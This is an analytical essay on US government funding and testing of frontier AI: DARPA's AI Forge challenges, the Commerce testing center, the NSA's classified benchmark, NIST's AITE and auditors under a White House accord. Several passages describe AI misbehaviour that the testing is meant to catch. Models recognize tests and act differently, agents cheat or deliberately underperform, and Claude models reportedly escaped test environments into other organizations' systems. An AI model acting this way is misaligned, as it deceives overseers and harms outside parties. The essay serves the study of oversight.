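DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the announcement, and all seven systems were available by late September 2025, according to the podcast notes for Voices from DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. This was sensible, since an overworked volunteer may not have time to install and run a research system, even a free one.

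DARPA's challenge seems to have sped up work on finding software flaws rather than changed its direction. Google's Big Sleep project had already used a language model to find a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in 2024, and security companies had good reason to do similar work. DARPA more plausibly changed the direction of the work by rewarding patches and requiring free release. Attackers can use a tool that finds flaws as easily as defenders can, but a good patch mainly helps defenders, and a company selling security software would not normally give it away.

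### The 15 challenges of AI Forge

AI Forge is the most direct attempt so far to steer frontier AI with research money. DARPA runs it with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST that works with AI companies. The White House called for such a program in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In January 2026 the organizers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and in June they published a list of research challenges.

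DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that national security needs AI that works in life-or-death situations, runs on old computer systems and passes strict certification. It says companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. DARPA also hopes that work on these problems will help "steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security needs.

The challenges fall under three headings. Interpretability means making a model's behavior understandable to people. Control means getting a system to do what its operators intend and stopping it when it doesn't. Adversarial robustness means keeping a system working under attack.

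| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behavior and predict its failures | Build models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help | Withstand poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that appear only after many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where every part of a system came from, including parts written by AI | Defend against attackers who learn and adapt |
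| Generate and check explanations automatically | Confine AI agents in secure environments | Keep a group of agents working when an attacker has taken over some of them |
| Explain an agent's goals, plans, tools and memory | Correct or pause an agent while it is running | Protect systems that keep learning after release |
| Judge scientific results that exceed human expertise | Design tests that predict performance in real use | Create trustworthy tests of robustness |

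Several of these challenges follow from earlier programs. The challenge on poisoned data builds on TrojAI. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that internet-scale training data are clean, so it asks for ways to limit the damage. The challenge on predictive tests responds to an old weakness of benchmarks and to a new problem, which is that a capable agent may notice it is being tested and behave differently. DARPA wants testers to disturb the environment suddenly and watch what the agent does, rather than give it a fixed list of questions.

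Most of the list would be familiar to AI safety researchers at companies. The challenge on confining agents is based on the assumption that an agent may not be trustworthy, perhaps because it has learned goals that differ from its operator's. But it also calls for barriers that stop an agent from leaking material between classification levels, which few commercial customers need. The argument that companies neglect a problem is strong for protecting classified data but much weaker for interpretability, which research teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have studied for years.

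### The forum and its first months

The program works through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. A nonprofit called Riverside Research collects short proposals from universities and passes them to a governing council, according to *About AI Forge*, on the website of GovSignals, the contractor that runs the forum's online platform. The council invites some teams to a pitch day and chooses the winners, who get 12 months to produce and demonstrate a result. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a large computer science department with several good ideas must choose one.

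In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to fund several projects a year at between $750,000 and $3 million or more each. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million. If the council funded ten projects a year at that level, they would cost $15 million. The cap does not cover computing, which the program provides separately along with access to frontier models. For many university groups, the computing and model access may be worth more than the grant, because they address the biggest obstacle to doing such research outside a company.

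Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source license, so any company can use them for free. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before joining a pitch. American AI research depends heavily on foreign students, so these rules will probably exclude or delay some capable people.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to the request for information, according to its *AI Forge* page. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The government sponsors included IARPA, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command. No companies appeared on the list of participants, although the program depends on their models and expertise. The first cycle then closed, and GovSignals promised a schedule for the next one on October 23.

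The organizers plan to revise the challenges every six months. In the first revision, they replaced the 15 challenges with nine broader ones and added a fourth heading, assurance, for deciding whether to keep trusting a system as conditions change. One new challenge is to control AI that does research and runs experiments by itself. Provenance and continual learning no longer have their own challenges, though they may fit under the broader ones.

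Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes quickly. TrojAI's original plan predated GPT-3, and the program needed an extension to cover language models. But a 12-month project will outlast two versions of the list, and a doctoral student needs several years to become an expert. Babel's teams had a fixed problem for nearly five years. If AI Forge changes its priorities too often, universities may treat it as a source of short contracts rather than a reason to hire.

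### What a small sum can do

A small program can influence a large industry if it pays for something the industry then copies, as DARPA did with its speech tests. AI Forge could do something similar by funding a good test of whether an agent stays within its limits. A company might well adopt such a test if each customer would otherwise invent its own.

Public funding trains researchers as well as producing methods. A company that starts to worry about hidden triggers can hire a student who has spent four years studying them. TrojAI and AI Forge both pay universities for this kind of work at a time when companies can offer researchers much more money to work on other things.

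Some people who care mainly about AI safety have welcomed the program for another reason. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls it "a crucial step" toward government and military use of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These supporters expect armed forces to use AI models anyway and think it would be better if they knew about the available safeguards.

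Companies that helped choose AI Forge's problems are more likely to use the answers. But DARPA also tells them that taking part will let them help "shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. If frontier companies have too much influence over the tests their own models will face, AI Forge could lose the independence that made DARPA's speech tests credible.

### Whose idea of safety

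National-security sponsors define safety by what their users need, and this affects the research. In its challenge on correcting agents, DARPA wants the corrections to happen "without degrading mission performance". The safest correction for a customer service agent is often to stop, but a military user may prefer an agent that keeps going.

DARPA's challenge on continual learning is a clearer example. A model that keeps learning after release can change in ways its testers never saw, and an attacker can feed it misleading data over months. DARPA takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. That may be right for a system that has to respond to a new kind of jamming within hours, but it settles the most important safety question, whether such a model should be used at all, before the research begins.

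None of the 15 challenges specifically addresses mistakes that harm some groups more than others, or limits on surveillance. Work on information barriers could protect privacy, and tools that record an agent's actions could help an inspector investigate abuse, but only if someone decides to use them that way. Even perfect control over a system is reassuring only if its operator's aims are acceptable.

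Agencies may also deploy more reliable models sooner and give them more work. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and an agency gives it 10,000 tasks a month. It will make about ten serious mistakes a month. If research cuts the error rate to one in 10,000 and the agency then gives it a million tasks a month, it will make about 100. The agency may still be better off, especially if people would have made more mistakes on the same tasks, but the research will not have reduced the total number of serious mistakes.

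This outcome would be intended. According to NSF's announcement, the program's working hypothesis is that such research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies", so AI Forge is meant to speed up deployment as well as steer development.

How much this matters depends on whether agencies would otherwise wait for better models. Often they don't seem to wait, since they were using Claude well before AI Forge published its list of unsolved problems. When agencies would use the models anyway, better control and interpretability would mostly prevent accidents.

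Unreliability is one of the main arguments against lethal autonomous weapons, and Anthropic made that argument to the Pentagon. If AI Forge succeeds, the argument will weaken, but Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance of Americans would remain, since it never depended on the model making mistakes.

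## Government testing of frontier AI models

AI Forge funds research on better safeguards, but someone still has to test what a finished model can do before its release. In the United States, this job belongs mainly to the Commerce Department and, since June 2026, the NSA. They can draw on four decades of shared tests of speech, translation and face recognition. However, DARPA and NIST designed most of those tests to improve systems or help agencies choose between them, and a government worried about a model may need a different kind of test.

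### Progress, purchases and danger

A test of an AI system can drive progress, inform buyers or detect danger. DARPA's speech tests drove progress. NIST's face recognition tests mainly inform buyers, such as a border agency choosing software. Tests for danger are meant to show whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network.

| Design choice | To drive progress | To inform buyers | To detect danger |
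|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | The developer's best | The product on sale, with its safeguards | One with its safeguards reduced |
| Main result | Ranking by average score | Errors and cost on the buyer's own task | The worst outcome after many attempts |
| Timing | At regular intervals | Before purchase and after updates | Before release |
| Audience | Everyone | Buyers | People who can fix or delay the model |

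Publishing scores works well when people want the measured ability to improve. A company that trained its speech recognizer to climb the rankings produced better transcripts. But if the government ranked models by how well they break into networks, a company that climbed that ranking would produce a better hacking tool. Some companies might try, since customers will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software. Criminals would also learn from the ranking which model to use. A company that wanted a low score could instead train its model to fail questions like those on the test while leaving most of the ability intact, which would make the score useless as a warning.

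Public competition could still help if the score measured how well a safeguard works, such as how rarely attackers can trick a model into helping them. The tester would also have to report how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

The government has tested AI's ability to find software flaws both publicly and in secret. DARPA published the finalists' results from its AI Cyber Challenge and paid prizes because it wanted the tools to improve and spread. The NSA's new benchmark of models' hacking abilities is classified because it is meant to identify models that may be dangerous.

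Danger tests also need many more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of network. That is a poor score on a leaderboard, and no buyer would pay for it, but an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who stopped after 20 attempts would have a 67% chance of seeing no success, and might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

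### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's testing office began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In the fall of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's job includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and working with the intelligence agencies on methods.

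Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the office access to major models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and they did not include other frontier companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The two earlier partnerships continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

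The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the three new partners agreed to supply versions of their models with few or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms earlier. Removing guardrails makes sense when testing for danger, because a model's refusals could hide what it would do for someone who got around them. The government did not disclose the agreements' details or what it would do about a bad result.

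The center also leads a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024. Its members include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The center is too small to employ experts on every kind of weapon, so it makes sense to use those at other agencies, but this also means that intelligence and defense agencies help decide what counts as dangerous.

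Besides looking for dangers, the center compares national progress in AI and advises government buyers. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the center ranked the model's general abilities using nine public benchmarks and an internal test called PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. NIST also lists an agreement to evaluate models for the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies.

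The US center for AI safety operates on $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

### The NSA's benchmark and the publishing halt

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA a central role in testing frontier AI models. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified method for measuring models' advanced hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to be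 "covered frontier models".

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a frontier AI model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory license.

Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse government testing, since a company that expects the government to restrict access to its models has a good reason to cooperate early. The administration had already opposed Anthropic's plan to let another 70 organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in widely used software. The Congressional Research Service also says that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

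Later in June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reported pause in *CAISI Letter*, and Senator Budd's office (2026) called for publication to resume.

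The Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November, but the halt seems to have been partial. The center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and NIST's recent announcements include the center's draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Americans may therefore have easier access to their government's assessment of a Chinese model than to its assessment of an American one.

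### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

Another part of NIST started a program in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that looks much more like the older tests. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party that will test models on data their developers have never seen. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit the systems. NIST (2026) promises data providers careful measurements of how top models perform on their own problem, so the program is useful to buyers as well as developers.

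In the first three tasks, models that handle both pictures and text analyze images. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the subjects as quantum dots (tiny pieces of semiconductor), genomics data and events in video. The video task falls under public safety, where NIST has experience from testing security camera software.

NIST plans to expand the program in four phases. In the first, it will add only a few tests and models while it learns to work with outsiders. It will then increase the variety of tasks and later their number, and eventually hopes to have hundreds of tests. NIST has not set dates for these phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many groups take part. It launched the program with results from one model, and testing of others was due to begin in August, according to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

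Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* calls AITE a program for "AI model safety analysis". The description is misleading because a high score for interpreting genomics data shows that a model is good at the task, not that it is safe. In some areas of biology, a higher score could be a reason for concern.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The government has left other checks to the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on its models during training and deployment, a separate internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee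 it all. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

In December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. The auditors will so start work before the companies have to settle the standards, and the first board meetings may have little to review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

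An auditor can examine things an outside test would miss, such as whether anybody at the company reads the alarms from its monitoring system. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, who under the accord reports to its board. Accountants work under a similar arrangement, but laws set their standards and investors can sue them. The accord creates no such penalties, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies comply.

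### Who can be a neutral referee

Like the evaluator in the older tests, the Commerce Department's center has no system of its own to promote, but its other duties make it harder to stay neutral. It must also evaluate rival countries' systems and protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its evaluation of a Chinese model may be accurate, but readers abroad have some reason to doubt it.

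Political control is a more immediate worry. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center attention and money it needs. Either way, the center would be easier to influence if it reported to politicians than if it reported to a measurement laboratory.

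The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its budget is about eight times that of the American center, though Britain has far fewer frontier companies. The institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, so other researchers can repeat or criticize its methods. Its December 2025 trends report gave overall findings from tests of more than 30 models without ranking companies. This is a reasonable compromise for tests of dangerous abilities, because the public can see how quickly an ability is growing without learning which model is best at it.

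The British institute is also part of a government department and relies largely on companies to grant access. A company may enter a face recognition test to try to win business, but it has much less to gain from a test that may show its product is dangerous. A tester that fears losing access may word its findings too cautiously. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download them. This may help explain why recent American assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, although evaluating foreign systems is also one of the center's assigned duties.

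### Hidden data and SWE-bench Verified

Hiding the test data, as the older tests did, is probably even more useful for frontier models, because companies train them on so much of the internet. Public test data can end up in the training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in August 2024. Human programmers had checked the problems. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault and has to write a repair. A scoring program then runs software tests to see whether the repair works. For more than a year, AI companies routinely quoted their scores when they announced a new model. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests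 that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Seeing the answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model can solve 60% of the problems by itself and also remembers the answers to a random 20% of them. Its score will be:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68

A better programmer that solves 65% of the problems and remembers none will score 65% and come second.

Faulty tests make this worse. For example, a test might accept a repair only if it uses a particular name for a piece of code, even though the problem description never mentions it. A model that works out a correct repair will probably fail, while a model that has memorized the original repair will pass. Rising scores near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memorization instead of better programming.

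Hiding the data would have prevented the memorizing but not the faulty tests. It might also have concealed the faults, since outsiders couldn't have inspected the questions. AITE will depend on NIST and its data providers to catch such mistakes. The center's evaluation of DeepSeek had the opposite weakness, because nine of its ten tests were public and the model's developers could have trained on them.

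Test data is also harder to keep hidden than it used to be. Face recognition vendors give NIST their software to run, but a frontier company is reluctant to hand over its most valuable model, which may also need a large number of expensive chips. If NIST instead sends its questions to the company's computers, the company could record them. NIST has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyze data without revealing it. These methods might eventually let NIST keep its questions secret and the company keep its model secret. Until then, the tester may have to trust the company or write new questions each time.

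### Measures and schedules

Word error rate remained useful for decades because speech recognizers perform one task. A frontier model may write software and summarize medical records, and no single measure covers both. NIST warns that results on AITE's first few tasks may be weak evidence of how a model will do on new ones. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which NIST published as a draft in August 2026, starts from the observation that evaluation methods vary a great deal between fields. Separate scores are less misleading for buyers than one overall grade, because buyers can look up the task they care about.

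A test for dangerous capabilities needs a fixed procedure as well as a fixed measure. A model may fail with ten minutes and no tools but succeed with a day, a web browser and 100 attempts, so two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Testers should report how much time, help and computing power the model had, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

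DARPA's regular schedule also doesn't suit frontier models well. Speech teams could prepare for an annual test, but a company releases a frontier model when it is ready and may update it a month later. AITE will test models in the order they arrive. Danger tests should happen after events such as the end of training or a major new ability, rather than on fixed dates. Testing just before release may also be too late for some risks, since a company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks.

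Tests also become too easy quickly. Labeled Faces in the Wild separated good systems from bad ones for most of a decade, but SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. Organizers of a progress test can write harder questions, but the problem is more serious for tests of danger. If a model fails an easy hacking exercise, that is some evidence that it can't manage a hard one, but a pass doesn't show whether it can do real damage. Once models pass, the tester has to build something closer to a real attack, which costs more and takes longer than writing questions. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 30 days allowed under the executive order may not be enough.

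### Who takes part

Participation in AITE is open, as in the speech tests. Anyone who accepts the rules can submit a model or a dataset, and NIST will name each model on a public leaderboard.

Testing AI models for danger requires complete coverage, because one dangerous model outside the system could do the harm that testing the others was meant to prevent. Unlike a competition, it does not need extra entrants, and nobody wants the losers to learn from the winner. Voluntary arrangements can't guarantee complete coverage. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the center but is not among the accord's six signatories, and a developer can decline to show the NSA anything.

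Smaller developers have a different complaint. In September 2026, 28 organizations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, wrote to Trump about the framework for the NSA's voluntary reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts small and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could entrench the leaders. The objection is fair even if the tests must stay secret, because a small company can't prepare for a review without knowing roughly what it involves.

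Adding more testers would be more useful than testing more models. Two teams that examine the same model separately may find different weaknesses, and each can notice when the other has given up too early. The American and British institutes did this in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

### When a model can recognize the test

Unlike a face recognition system, which processes a NIST test photograph like any other, a language model may process a test differently from a real task because it can detect clues, such as an unusually tidy problem or a company with an invented name. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, good results do not show how it behaves elsewhere.

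This matters a lot when testing whether an agent will deceive its operator or misuse a password, but little when testing translation, because the model has no obvious reason to translate worse outside the test. More realistic tests help, as do the sudden changes to the environment that AI Forge wants researchers to try. But realism is hard to check, because a model may notice clues that it is being tested without mentioning them. Testers should therefore treat a clean result as weaker evidence for a highly capable model than for a simple one, and companies need to keep monitoring models after release.

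Agents can also cheat, a problem the center has discussed on its research blog. An agent with web access might look up the answer to a hacking exercise instead of working it out, which would inflate its score. A model that deliberately held back would score too low. Evaluators who read the record of an agent's actions can catch cheating much more easily than deliberate underperformance.

Some tests have caused the kind of incident they were meant to prevent. Mascellino reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models got outside the intended environment. A government that tests the most capable models with reduced safeguards therefore needs very secure computers. NIST has begun publishing advice on preparing for such incidents.

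### Secrecy when intelligence agencies take part

NIST kept the photographs for its face recognition tests secret but published the scores, including the large differences in error rates between demographic groups. An agency can therefore keep its test questions secret and still publish the results. Much more of the NSA's review is secret. On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finished the framework for the voluntary reviews, but it did not release the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

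There are good reasons to keep some of this testing secret and to involve the NSA. A detailed report on how a model broke into a hospital's network would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. The NSA may also want to test models on unrepaired software flaws, which it can't safely publish. It probably knows more about computer attacks than any civilian agency, so leaving it out would make the tests worse. Companies may be more willing to share an unfinished model if they trust the government to keep its weaknesses private.

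But the NSA is not neutral. It breaks into foreign computer networks, so its operators may want the same models that alarm its testers. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants early access to powerful models might be slow to recommend withholding them from everyone. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to giving an intelligence agency this role because the public may never learn what the evaluations conclude.

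The NSA's director also helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this arrangement leaves no outsider to catch technical mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure buildings and experts, and they don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department and the agencies that would make the final decision. They would probably catch measurement errors, but they are less likely to tell their main customer that it has a conflict of interest.

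Oversight of the accord raises a similar concern. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the auditors' deadlines. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the defense official who had fought Anthropic over its limits on military use. An official can reasonably want a company to be safe and also want its model for the armed forces, but outsiders would more easily trust the result if different people handled the two questions.

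The coalition that wrote to Trump accepts that the government may have to withhold some details, and that seems right. The questions, attack methods and results for unrepaired flaws should stay secret. The government could still publish who makes the decisions, a general description of what a model must be able to do to count as covered, how many models it has reviewed and which large developers declined to take part. None of this would help an attacker much. Congress's intelligence committees, which already handle classified material, could receive the full results and compare them with what the NSA later did with the models.
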